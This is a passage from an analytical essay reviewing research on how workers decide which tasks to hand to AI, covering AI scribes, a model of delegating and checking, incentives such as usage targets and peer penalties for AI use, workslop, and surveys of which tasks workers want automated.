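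Dizon and colleagues call the result on risk inconclusive, because message counts don't show whether the students used AI carefully. The risk may also have been too small to matter. The students were told to delete those records in an application built for the experiment, so a mistake probably had little consequence for them. The developers in METR's study, who had real work at stake, did seem to have some idea of where AI helped.

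### Learning what to hand over

Most participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment learned which maths problems to give the AI, but they found out after every choice whether it had been right. Workers rarely get such quick and clear feedback. If workers learn anyway, experienced users should be better than new ones at choosing which tasks to delegate.

Anthropic's March 2026 *Economic Index report* compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude from the transcripts. These users also brought it work that required more education, so they hadn't simply switched to easy tasks.

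When Anthropic compared only people doing the same narrow task, the gap shrank to about 3 points. Choosing better kinds of task can't explain those 3 points, so it could explain at most about 2 of the original 5. Even this split is uncertain, because the gap rose to about 4 points once Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the type of use and the country. People who had chosen badly may also have given up on Claude within six months, which would make the remaining users look more skilled even if nobody had learned anything.

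There is better evidence that users match the model to the task. Paying users picked Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, for 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 73% of developers said they matched models to the difficulty of the task. But choosing between two models is easier than deciding whether to delegate a task or do it oneself, which also requires knowing one's own weaknesses.

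Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, studied 9,427 code changes that agents had written for public software projects up to August 2025. They classed the fifth of developers who had contributed most to their project as "core" and the rest as "peripheral". Documentation and testing, which many developers find tedious, made up 42.7% of the core developers' accepted changes. The peripheral developers used agents about equally for documentation, testing, new features and bug fixes, with each making up 18.7% to 19.8% of their changes. Cynthia and colleagues contrast the two groups, but documentation and testing together still made up between 37% and 40% of the peripheral developers' changes.

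The two groups differed more in how they checked the work. Peripheral developers accepted 19.1% of changes without running any automated checks, compared with 11.2% for core developers. Projects accepted about 72% to 73% of the agents' changes from each group, so there is no sign that core developers picked tasks the agents did better. The study measured experience with the project, not with AI. In a small check, *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) found no significant link between how often people used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and how much they gained from a more autonomous agent.

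Knowing the subject seems to matter more than time spent with the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Among sessions on similar work of similar value, 15% of those by novices in the subject ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% for users with intermediate or greater expertise. However, Claude rated each person's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the person corrected Claude or Claude corrected the person, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

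If the difference is real, it complicates one of the staff's criteria, delegating simple tasks outside their expertise. Workers gain the least from AI on those tasks and are least able to check its work. Delegating them can still be sensible, because the workers would also do badly on their own.

### When a boring task is hard to check

Anthropic's staff named boredom and ease of checking as reasons to delegate, but a boring task, such as writing medical notes, can be hard to check. Many clinics now use AI "scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the doctor to correct and sign.

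Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, compared an AI scribe's drafts with the final notes for 248 cases at a Melbourne hospital. The scribe wrote about 44,500 words. Doctors deleted 2,274 words and added 18,140. Most of the additions were things said in the consultation that the scribe had left out, including 81% of the additions to the history of the patient's complaint and 95.5% of the additions to the doctor's impression.

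A missing fact is harder to notice than a wrong one, because every sentence in the draft can be correct. To notice an omission, the doctor has to remember what the patient said, and the final notes show only the omissions that doctors caught. Akhlaghi and colleagues estimate that the scribe cut the time spent on notes from 17.4 hours to 10.3, but they calculated this from typical typing and reading speeds and didn't time anyone. They allowed for one reading of each draft at normal speed and no time to recall what was missing, so the true saving may be smaller. The scribe's maker supplied the software and is listed among the authors' affiliations.

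Doctors may also underestimate how often such tools fail. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of software that transcribes clinical speech, reports that independent evaluations found more errors than users perceived. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* warns that a scribe's errors may stand out less than a doctor's own and be harder to catch in routine review. Doctors needn't write every note themselves, but they can't assume that the AI's draft will be reliable or easy to check just because the note is tedious to write.

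### Relief from tedium as a benefit

Someone who thinks workers choose sensibly could object that the benchmark includes time and effort but not dislike. In the earlier example, escaping task B was worth 15 to the worker, which left her 5 better off and her employer 10 worse off. But tedious work can wear people out, and this costs employers money when staff leave or make mistakes. If relieving her of B saves the employer more than 10 in this way, both gain from a choice that counts as over-delegation under the benchmark.

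Much of the evidence on whether relief has such effects comes from studies of AI scribes. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a study of 263 clinicians in six US health systems, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no comparison group, so other changes during that month could have contributed.

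In *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, Gong, Bang and Lee (2026) combined three before-and-after studies of AI scribes and found that the odds of burnout roughly halved (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.86). However, they estimate that the ratio in a new clinic could be anywhere from 0.06 to 3.82, so the odds of burnout could also rise substantially. The clinicians were volunteers who had adopted the tool early. The evidence was mixed for AI that reads scans or supports clinical decisions, and some of these tools increased workload.

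Randomised trials, which avoid some of these problems, also point to a benefit. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* reviews three. In one, scribes cut the time spent on notes by about 9.5% and reduced some measures of burnout, but they also made clinically significant errors that doctors had to correct. The other two found less exhaustion or burnout.

The relief doesn't seem to require large time savings, but it isn't guaranteed. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, doctors who used a scribe heavily saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes. Most doctors in the study believed they were saving hours each week, and they reported a lower workload, but burnout didn't change significantly. A doctor who overestimates the time saved may still be right to use the scribe if she finds correcting a draft less draining than writing one.

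In a survey by the consultancy BCG, workers who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15% lower, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. But those whose work with AI required close oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload (Fortune, 2026). The data are self-reported, and BCG advises companies on AI. Less exhausted workers may also find it easier to automate their chores. Still, the results suggest that handing over a tedious task brings less relief if supervising the AI is tiring too.

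In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 72% of developers said that agents made coding more enjoyable, and 83% said that agents reduced their workload. But when they rated ten supervision activities, 63% found at least half of them very or extremely demanding, especially understanding code they hadn't written. At Anthropic, some staff were glad to lose the drudgery, while others missed writing code. One said that spending the day prompting Claude was neither fun nor fulfilling.

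The people who get relief from delegating also aren't always the ones who bear the consequences of errors. A less exhausted doctor may take better care of her patients, but they are the ones at risk if she signs a note that is missing something important.

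## The view that incentives reward the wrong choice

A worker can be right about the AI's accuracy, her own accuracy and the time she will save, and still hand over the wrong task. This happens if she saves effort while somebody else bears most of the harm from errors, as with the doctor who signs an incomplete note. Better information about the AI won't change her choice.

### A model of delegating and checking

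Huang and colleagues set this out in a mathematical model in which a worker chooses two numbers. She chooses d, the probability that she gives a task to the AI, and s, the effort she puts into checking the output. Both run from 0 to 1. If she catches an error, she redoes the task by hand, with her usual cost and her usual chance of success. The two choices determine how often the work is right and how much effort it takes:

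chance of success = (1 − d) × own success rate + d × [AI success rate + (1 − AI success rate) × chance of catching an error × own success rate]

cost = (1 − d) × own cost + d × [AI's running cost + checking cost + (1 − AI success rate) × chance of catching an error × own cost]

More checking catches more errors, but each extra bit of effort catches fewer than the last. In the paper's main example, the chance of catching an error is

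1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 2αs)

where α measures how good the worker is at spotting the AI's errors. With α = 0 she never catches any. With α = 1 and full effort, she catches two thirds of them.

The worker and the institution that employs her get different payoffs from the same work. In the example, the worker gains 8 from a success, loses 6 from a failure and bears the full cost of the effort. The institution gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure and bears only 30% of the effort cost. The worker chooses whatever is best for her, and the institution has to accept her choice.

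The AI in the example is right 65% of the time and costs nothing to run, while the worker is right 75% of the time. Full checking effort costs her 1. If doing the task by hand costs her 3, the payoffs are:

| How the task gets done | Chance of success | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| By AI, unchecked | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| By AI, checked by a worker with α = 1 | 80% | 3.9 | 8.4 |

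A worker who can't spot the AI's errors delegates without checking. Compared with working by hand, she gains 1.6 and the institution loses 1.7. Applying the simple benchmark to each of them shows why. Delegating lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points. Success is worth 14 more to her than failure, so she loses 1.4 from the extra errors but saves 3 in effort. Success is worth 26 more to the institution than failure, so it loses 2.6 from the errors and gains only 0.9 from its share of the saved effort.

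A worker with α = 1 also delegates, but she chooses a checking effort of about 0.65 and catches 56% of the AI's errors. She and the institution both do better than if she worked by hand, so the conflict depends on how well she checks as well as on the payoffs. With a manual cost of 3, checking isn't worth the effort for her if α is below about 0.19. Between 0.19 and 0.37 she checks, but too little to make up for the AI's extra errors, and the institution would still prefer her to work by hand.

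### Why small differences can change behaviour abruptly

For any given checking effort, the worker's payoff changes linearly with d. She therefore does best to delegate every task of a given kind if delegating one leaves her better off, and none if it leaves her worse off. A value of d between 0 and 1 can be best only if she is exactly indifferent, so a tiny change in her ability can move her from never delegating to always delegating.

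Suppose doing the task by hand lowers her payoff by only 1. If α, her skill at spotting errors, is 0.35, she does every task by hand and the institution gets 7.2. If α rises to 0.36, she delegates every task and checks with an effort of 0.76. Her own payoff barely changes (3.50 to 3.52), but the institution's falls to about 7.0, because delegating is now just worthwhile for her but not yet for the institution. Once α is above about 0.39, the institution gains from her delegating too.

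Real workers probably switch less sharply than the model predicts. The model treats all tasks as equally difficult, and when Huang and colleagues let the difficulty vary, the boundaries between good and bad outcomes became smoother. When they added a small cost that rises with the share of work delegated, some workers delegated only part of it. Even in the main example, workers move gradually from unchecked to checked delegation. With a manual cost of 3, a worker with α = 0.20 puts only about 0.06 of effort into checking. The conflict of interest remained in all these versions, so it matters more than the abrupt switch for judging this view.

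### When better AI or better information makes things worse

A more accurate AI can make over-delegation worse, because people who were working by hand may start delegating. For example, a worker with a manual cost of 1 who can't spot errors works by hand when the AI is right 65% of the time, and the institution gets 7.2. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating gives her 3.8, compared with 3.5 by hand, so she delegates everything without checking and the institution gets 6.2.

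In this example, the institution is worse off only while the AI's success rate is between about 68%, the point at which she starts delegating, and about 74%. Further improvement benefits both of them. Because AI models are improving quickly, a given task might not stay in this range for long, though harder tasks could enter it as easier ones leave.

Huang and colleagues also consider a worker who misjudges the AI's accuracy. Overestimating it makes over-delegation worse. If the worker with a manual cost of 1 thinks the AI is right 70% of the time when the true figure is 65%, she delegates without checking. She then gets 3.1 instead of 3.5, and the institution gets 4.9 instead of 7.2. Because she also loses from this mistake, she has a reason to want it corrected.

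A worker who underestimates the AI can make the institution better off. Suppose the manual cost is 2, the AI is right 65% of the time, and the worker can't spot its errors. If she knows the AI's true accuracy, she delegates, which gives her 3.1 and the institution 4.9. If she thinks the AI is right only 60% of the time, she works by hand, which gives her 2.5 and the institution 6.9. Correcting her belief would therefore make her better off by 0.6 and the institution worse off by 2. But if a worker checks well, the same pessimism could keep the institution from benefiting from good delegation. An accurate training course on what AI can do might therefore improve some workers' output and worsen others'.

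### Changing the payoffs

A bonus for success can correct the worker's choice, but it may not be worth paying when her manual cost is high. Huang and colleagues consider a bonus of 1 per success, paid out of the institution's gain. For a worker who can't spot errors and has a manual cost of 1.45, this is just enough to make her work by hand, and the institution's payoff rises from 4.9 to 6.3 after paying the bonus. If her manual cost is 3, she still delegates without checking, and the institution's payoff falls to 4.25. Changing her choice would take a bonus of more than 16, but a success is worth only 14 to the institution.

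The institution could also reward checking directly. For a worker with α = 0.3 and a manual cost of 3, a reward of 0.2 per unit of checking effort raises her effort from 0.42 to 0.67 and the institution's payoff, net of the reward, from 6.1 to 6.4. But the institution has to observe how hard she checks. If it can see only how long she had a document open, she can earn the reward without reading it.

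The paper also compares training workers to spot AI errors with training them to do the task more efficiently by hand. If both kinds of training cost the same, a worker usually needs less training in spotting errors to reach the institution's standard. Time limits are counterproductive because a worker who lacks time to do the task by hand may have to delegate it, and may then lack time to check the result properly.

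All these results depend on numbers chosen to illustrate the model. Huang and colleagues show how to estimate some of them from real data, using one clinician's readings of 38 X-ray cases. The clinician got all 14 findings right in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with AI, while the AI alone did so in 36.8%. This implies that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. The exercise doesn't test the model, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers who collected the data decided when the clinician saw the AI's predictions, so the data contain no choice to delegate. The clinician also took longer with AI than without it, and Huang and colleagues get the model's time saving only by subtracting an estimate of the time spent using the software.

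### Following AI less when somebody is watching

Incentives can also make people use AI too little. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) paid 450 freelancers on Upwork $10 each to sort 50 blurred photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they chose a label and then saw an AI's suggestion. If the two differed, they could keep their own label or switch to the AI's. Almog told them that the AI was right 85% of the time.

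The freelancers also knew that 30% of them would get a second job at double the pay, based partly on scores from a human resources specialist. Some knew the specialist would see only how many of their final answers were right. The others knew the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told everyone that the specialist had been instructed to look for the people likely to be most accurate if they repeated the task with the same AI.

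| | Specialist sees accuracy only | Specialist also sees AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all photographs | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final answers right | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Almost any reluctance to follow the AI was a mistake in this task. The freelancers got about 55% of the photographs right before seeing the AI's answer, and none of them did better alone than the AI. Following every suggestion would have raised their accuracy to about 85%. Those whose AI use was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answer, but they were no more accurate and no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog randomly undid 14% of the switches in the other group's results, the benefit from AI fell to almost exactly the level in the visible group.

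Almog describes the freelancers' choice with a simple rule. If the specialist cares only about accuracy, switch whenever your confidence in your own answer is below the AI's accuracy. If the specialist also penalises AI use, switch only when

own confidence < AI's accuracy − penalty

where the penalty is how much one more switch lowers the score, relative to how much one more right answer raises it. Evidence on the size of the penalty comes from the second job, in which 93 of the returning freelancers scored other workers' records. They earned more if the people they rated highly did well, so they had reason to judge fairly. They added 1 point for each extra percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 for each extra percentage point of AI use. If freelancers expected the specialist to do the same, they should have switched only when they were less than 49% sure of their own answer (0.85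 − 0.36).

The freelancers' fear of looking bad was probably reasonable, since their peers marked people down for using AI. It was also hard to remove, as telling a third group that the specialist already knew about their strong record made no difference. When freelancers were asked which of three qualities they wanted a public reference to mention, 12% of those whose AI use was private chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 26% of those who expected the reference to reveal how much they had used AI.

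The experiment measures how people take advice rather than how they delegate, because the freelancers had already done the task themselves. Switching saved them no effort, so they had less reason to use the AI than someone with a report to write. An office worker who would save an hour might care less about how using AI looks. But Almog argues that the effect could be larger in ordinary workplaces, because most managers don't promise to judge people on accuracy alone.

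Some workers may also fear that using AI will help their employer replace them. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) describes how Meta installed software on employees' computers in April 2026 to record their mouse movements, keystrokes and screens as training data for AI. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition asking Meta to cancel the programme or make it optional, and by June the company had scaled it back. Gans and Landry model workers who hold back information that an AI needs to learn their job, for example by leaving unusual cases unlabelled. They find that a firm can prevent the resulting slowdown in training by offering a credible bonus for completing it. A worker who keeps a suitable task from AI could have the same motive, but the model doesn't cover that choice.

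### Employers who require or count AI use

Almog's rule also covers evaluators who reward AI use. The penalty then becomes negative, and a worker should follow the AI even when she thinks her own answer is more likely to be correct. This also lowers her performance. Some employers have created this kind of reward by setting targets for AI use or including it in performance reviews.

Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a large medical device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to its AI assistant. Many people used the assistant for the first time after the rule came in. But the number of queries per person clustered at exactly the required minimum, and 31% of queries either repeated earlier ones or were unrelated to work.

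The company later halved the target to 100 at different times in different branches, so the researchers could compare branches. Total queries fell by 30%. Repeated and off-task queries made up about 90% of this fall, while the change in other work queries was too small to distinguish from zero. The higher target seems to have added almost nothing to real use of the assistant.

The sales staff's monthly sales also rose by 7% after the cut. This is a surprisingly large gain from sending fewer pointless queries, and worth replicating at another company. Gong and colleagues provide strong evidence that workers respond to what their employer counts. Their evidence that targets make people delegate the wrong tasks is weaker, because someone who sends the same question ten times isn't delegating anything. A query count also can't show whether the remaining queries were for suitable tasks.

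Technology companies have had similar trouble with tokens, the small pieces of text that providers count to measure AI use. Running up a high count to look productive is called "tokenmaxxing". Amazon had a leaderboard of token use, which Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) presents as a warning to other employers. In October 2026 Amazon told its engineers to judge AI by what it does for customers and the business, and warned that heavy use can add cost and complexity without better results, according to Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026). The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) reports that other firms have begun to change their incentives as the bills arrive. These companies noticed the cost of tokens,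 which appears on an invoice, but the cost of work that AI did badly is much harder to see.

A worker may therefore face opposite pressures in the same job. Her employer counts her AI queries and wants more of them, while the colleague who reads her report thinks less of her for using AI. She could satisfy both by sending many queries whose results nobody else will see and writing the report herself, even if the AI would have written it better.

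### Costs that fall on colleagues

In many offices, a worker's bad choice about what to delegate to AI makes more work for a colleague. "Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to check it, correct it or work out what it means.

*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reports a survey in which 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI moving work to the people who receive its output. They had to verify claims, cut unnecessary text or redo work they could themselves have asked an AI to do. A few complained about colleagues who send AI output with a note asking the reader to verify it. One wrote that "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!" Respondents answered in their own words, so the 18.9% doesn't measure how many workers have the problem.

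Some workers seem to know that the AI work they send is poor. In a 2025 survey by the coaching company BetterUp and researchers at Stanford, 18% of people who used AI at work admitted sending AI content that was unhelpful, low effort or low quality, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025). Wrong beliefs about the AI don't easily explain this, unless the senders realised only afterwards how bad the work was. The survey also produced an estimate that workslop costs $186 a month per affected employee, but this is a rough calculation from a company with services to sell and deserves little weight.

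Senders do face some consequences, since about half the people in that survey thought less of a colleague's creativity, ability and reliability after receiving workslop from them. But this deters people only if others can tell they used AI, and many hide it. University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* reports that 61% of employees had avoided revealing when they used AI and 55% had passed off AI material as their own. If colleagues penalise AI use whether or not the work is good, as Almog's freelancers did, people who use it well also have a reason to hide it. Hidden use makes it harder to trace an error back to the person who should have caught it.

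The best measurements come from software, where public records show who wrote each change and who reviewed it. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied open-source projects owned by Microsoft after GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. The researchers compared contributors who used programming languages Copilot officially supported with those who used other languages. Less active contributors submitted more code, and the submitted code needed 2.4% more rework. The most active developers reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer changes of their own.

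Xu and colleagues conclude that the gains of some contributors became a burden on others. Experienced developers did 6.5% more reviewing and 19% less coding, which fits that conclusion. But the extra reviewing would account for the whole drop in coding only if they spent almost three times as long on reviewing as on coding, or if each review took longer than before. They may also have had other reasons to write less code. Copilot in 2021 was far less capable than current tools, so these figures are weak evidence about the quality of AI code today. Somebody still has to review the code, though, and in Chen and Stratton's more recent study of 718 firms, reviews took longer once firms used agents. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of developers' online discussions, also identifies the burden on reviewers as a theme, and names AI tools imposed by employers as one cause of poor AI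 output.

The open-source project cURL had this incentive problem when it paid rewards to people who reported security flaws. AI let people write reports with almost no effort, so a sender could win money if a report was right and lost almost nothing if it was wrong. Even a sender who knew that the AI was wrong 99 times in 100 would have had good reason to keep sending reports, while the project's volunteers had to investigate every one. Xu and colleagues recount that cURL ended the rewards in January 2026 because AI-generated reports were taking up its reviewers' attention without revealing real flaws.

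### How to tell incentives from bias

None of these studies randomly changed who bears the consequences of the AI's errors, which would be the most direct test. An experiment could give everyone the same tasks and the same AI, then randomly assign some people to correct the AI's errors in their own work later, while a stranger corrects them for everyone else. If people delegate less or check more when they have to make the corrections themselves, the incentives matter.

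The model's sharper prediction is that raising the stakes would have opposite effects on workers who delegate because of incentives and those who delegate because of wrong beliefs. The worker with a manual cost of 3 who can't spot the AI's errors delegates even though she knows that the AI is less accurate than she is, because success is worth only 14 more to her than failure. If an experimenter raised that difference above 30, she would work by hand. A worker who wrongly believed that the AI was right 80% of the time would become more determined to delegate as the stakes rose, because she would think the AI was the better worker.

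A second test is to tell people the AI's true accuracy, which should change the choices only of those who had misjudged it. An experiment could combine both tests by varying whether people get this information and who bears the consequences of errors. It should also ask people beforehand how accurate they think the AI is, because higher stakes might make them study its answers more carefully and correct their beliefs.

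Incentives are harder to separate from effort aversion because the two work together. The more a worker dislikes a task, the more she gains by delegating it, and her incentives determine how much of the resulting harm she has to weigh against that gain. If she knows the odds and bears every loss herself but still keeps delegating badly, her dislike of the work must be the reason. Some people may do this, since paying participants for their points in the reminder experiments reduced their overuse of reminders but did not end it.

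## Which tasks workers want to hand over and which they do

The explanations differ on how a worker chooses which tasks to hand over. A worker who mainly avoids work she dislikes hands over the dull tasks, A and B, while one who mainly goes by how reliable the AI is hands over A and C. Researchers have looked for these patterns in surveys of which tasks people want to give to AI and in records of which tasks they do give it.

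### What 1,500 workers said they wanted

For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) built the WORKBank database at Stanford. Between January and May 2025, they asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks. They took the tasks from a US Department of Labor database, keeping those that people can do on a computer and do at least monthly. Workers rated only tasks they had done themselves. For each task, they rated how worried they would be about their job if AI could do it, and how much they enjoyed it, leaving pay aside. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want AI to do the task for them if AI could do it completely. Separately, 52 AI researchers and engineers rated how far current AI systems could do the tasks, and at least two of them rated each task.

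Workers' average desire to hand over a task was above the midpoint of the scale for 46.1% of tasks. Many of the tasks they most wanted to hand over involved record-keeping or administration. Tax preparers gave the maximum score of 5 to scheduling appointments with clients, and payroll clerks gave 4.6 to correcting past pay errors. Editors gave 1.6 to writing articles, and graphic designers gave 1.7 to sketching ideas. Some non-creative work also scored low, with accountants giving 1.75 to preparing and examining financial records.

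When workers gave a rating of 3 or more, the survey asked them why and let them tick several reasons. The most common was freeing up time for higher-value work (69%), followed by the task being repetitive or tedious (47%), improving the quality of their work (47%) and the task being stressful or draining (26%). Workers might tick the top reason because AI really would save them time, because they overestimate how much it would save, or because they think of work they dislike as "lower-value".

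The list had no option for AI being reliable at the task or for the result being easy to check, so these answers can't show how much either mattered. Workers did raise reliability when they talked freely about using AI in spoken interviews before the ratings. In those interviews, 28% expressed some fear or concern. Of that group, 45% didn't trust AI's accuracy or ability, while only 23% feared that it would replace them.

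### Enjoyment and ability as guides to what workers want

Shao and colleagues sorted the tasks into four zones by whether workers wanted to hand them over and whether experts thought AI could do them.

| Zone | Workers' desire | Experts' rating of AI | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Green light" | High | High | 43.1% |
| "Red light" | Low | High | 31.6% |
| "R&D opportunity" | High | Low | 12.7% |
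| "Low priority" | Low | Low | 12.6% |

Experts gave AI a high rating on 77% of the tasks workers wanted to hand over and 72% of those they would rather keep. So by the experts' ratings, a worker who handed over every task she wanted to would do hardly better than one who chose at random. Tasks that workers want to hand over but AI can't do well were also much less common than tasks that AI can do but workers want to keep. If workers delegated according to their wishes, they might more often delegate too little than too much. But a high rating doesn't mean AI does the task better than the worker, and workers may have good reasons to keep a task.

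Across tasks, workers' desire to hand over the work had a rank correlation of 0.17 with experts' ratings of AI's ability to do it, −0.28 with enjoyment and −0.22 with worry about losing the job. Taken at face value, enjoyment predicts what workers want to hand over slightly better than AI's ability does, but neither predicts it well.

The comparison is unfair to ability, though, because of how much workers disagreed. After adjusting for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, Shao and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of the remaining variation in desire was between tasks. The rest was between people rating the same task, or noise. There were at most about eight ratings per task on average, so a standard formula gives the share of the variation in the task averages that reflects real differences between tasks:

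(8 × 0.05) ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.30

With averages this noisy, a true correlation of 0.31 with the experts' ratings would appear as 0.17 (0.31 × √0.30). The correlation with enjoyment should shrink less, because the same workers rated both enjoyment and desire. A worker who was unusually fed up with a task would lower its average enjoyment and raise the average desire to hand it over, which strengthens the correlation.

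Workers were also told in the question to suppose that AI could do the task completely, so those who took this literally had no reason to consider how well AI does it today. The experts gave opinions about the AI systems of early 2025 without testing any of them on the tasks.

### Surveys in which trust matters most

Two other surveys asked people both what they wanted to delegate and how much they trusted AI to do it. In both surveys, trust was the best predictor of what people wanted to delegate. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) collected about 1,000 responses on 100 tasks, from medical diagnosis to breaking up with a partner. Each participant considered one task and chose between doing it without AI, leading with AI's help, letting AI lead, and leaving it entirely to AI. Half imagined doing the task themselves, and half imagined asking someone else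 to do it.

The table shows how strongly agreement with various statements correlated with wanting to delegate more.

| Statement about the task | Doing it oneself | Asking someone else |
|---|---|---|
| I trust the AI to complete it reliably | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| I trust the AI to protect my interests and share my values | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| It requires social skills | −0.30 | −0.29 |
| It requires creativity | −0.22 | −0.29 |
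| I would want to do it anyway, for example because it is fun | −0.10 (not significant) | Not asked |
| It requires a great deal of time or effort | Not significant | −0.12 (not significant) |

The last row doesn't show the clear positive correlation that effort aversion would predict. Enjoyment could still matter for particular tasks. People trusted AI about equally to read bedtime stories to their child and to schedule an important meeting (3.2 and 3.6 out of 5), but they wanted much less AI involvement in the stories, which they found far more motivating. Only five people rated each task, so this is an illustration at best.

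Trust's lead over the other factors may partly come from how the survey's questions were designed. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (2019), pointed out in the published reviews that people could confuse trusting AI to complete a task with thinking they should delegate it. The reviewer also noted that the survey never asked whether people found the task annoying to do. Ratings of how fun a task is don't fully capture this, since many tasks are neither fun nor annoying. And because each person rated only one task, the correlation between trust and wanting to delegate could also mean that people who like AI trust it more and want more of it, whatever the task.

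Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, partly avoided this last problem. They surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI and asked each about nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. Participants rated from 0 to 4 how much of each task they would want AI to do if it could do all of it. Ratings were highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) and lowest for mental health (1.51). Workplace tasks were in the lower half at 1.96. Participants wanted AI to do the whole task in 11% of workplace cases, compared with 25% of communication cases.

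Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how each belief or attitude was related to these ratings, holding the others fixed and adjusting for general attitudes to AI. Each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.47 more points of desired automation. Each extra point of worry that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling was associated with 0.08 fewer points. Workers who expected to save money or had used AI for the same task before also tended to want more automation.

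Worry that life would be less fulfilling without a task is a poor measure of how much someone dislikes doing it. Someone can hate filling in expense claims but not think that giving them up would make her life any more or less fulfilling. The survey also asked people who had done a task how they felt about doing it. That question is much closer to what the effort aversion view is about, but the main model doesn't include the answers.

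Trust mattered even though the question told people to suppose that AI could do the whole task. Respondents may not have accepted the supposition, or their trust may have been about other things, such as whose interests the AI serves. WORKBank used similar wording, as did Ghia and colleagues' study of pointless tasks, so some workers in those surveys who wanted to keep a task may still have expected AI to get it wrong.

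The surveys therefore conflict less than they seem to. People's desire to hand over a task is closely related to how much they trust AI with it, and only loosely related to how well experts think AI can do it. This is roughly what the wrong-beliefs view predicts, since it holds that people try to delegate the tasks AI does reliably but misjudge which ones those are. But dislike of a task could produce the same pattern if people persuade themselves that they can trust AI with the tasks they want to get rid of.

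### Why wishes and use diverge

People don't always hand over the tasks they say they want to. Shao and colleagues compared their survey with records of Claude conversations from December 2024 and January 2025, and found that the ten occupations in which workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use. They conclude that usage data may lag behind what workers need, because early adopters and particular kinds of job dominate the data.

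This comparison is between occupations, so it can't show how individual workers choose among their tasks. Suppose 100 payroll clerks each dislike eight of their ten tasks, and 100 programmers each dislike two of their ten. All the programmers have access to AI, but only two of the clerks do. If everyone with access hands over exactly the tasks they dislike, the clerks hand over 16 tasks and the programmers 200. The clerks then account for only about 7% of use, even though they dislike more of their work and everyone with access chooses tasks by dislike alone.

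The usage records also sort conversations by the occupation that a task belongs to rather than by the user's job, so a scientist who asks Claude to fix a program counts towards programming. In a later survey of Claude users by Anthropic (2026), managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, so managers probably use Claude largely for other things. In January 2025, a chatbot could also do little to help with some of the tasks workers most wanted to hand over, such as backing up a website's files.

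### What people bring to Claude

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on what people use Claude for. The January 2026 edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), analysed a million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and a million records from its API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. All were from one week in November 2025. Of the Claude.ai conversations, 46% were for work and the rest were for personal use or coursework.

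Claude made most of the measurements by answering questions about each transcript. It estimated that the average task on Claude.ai would take a skilled person working alone 3.1 hours, and the average API task 1.7 hours. It also judged whether it had succeeded at each task.

| | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, all tasks | 67% | 49% |
| Time at which success falls to 50% | About 19 hours (extrapolated) | 3.5 hours |

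On Claude.ai, the success rate fell only slightly as requests grew more complex, from 70% for those that someone without a full high school education could understand to 66% for those that take a college education. On the API, it fell from about 60% for tasks of under an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more. Appel and colleagues suggest that Claude.ai does better because people can correct Claude as they go, whereas each API record contains a single request and reply.

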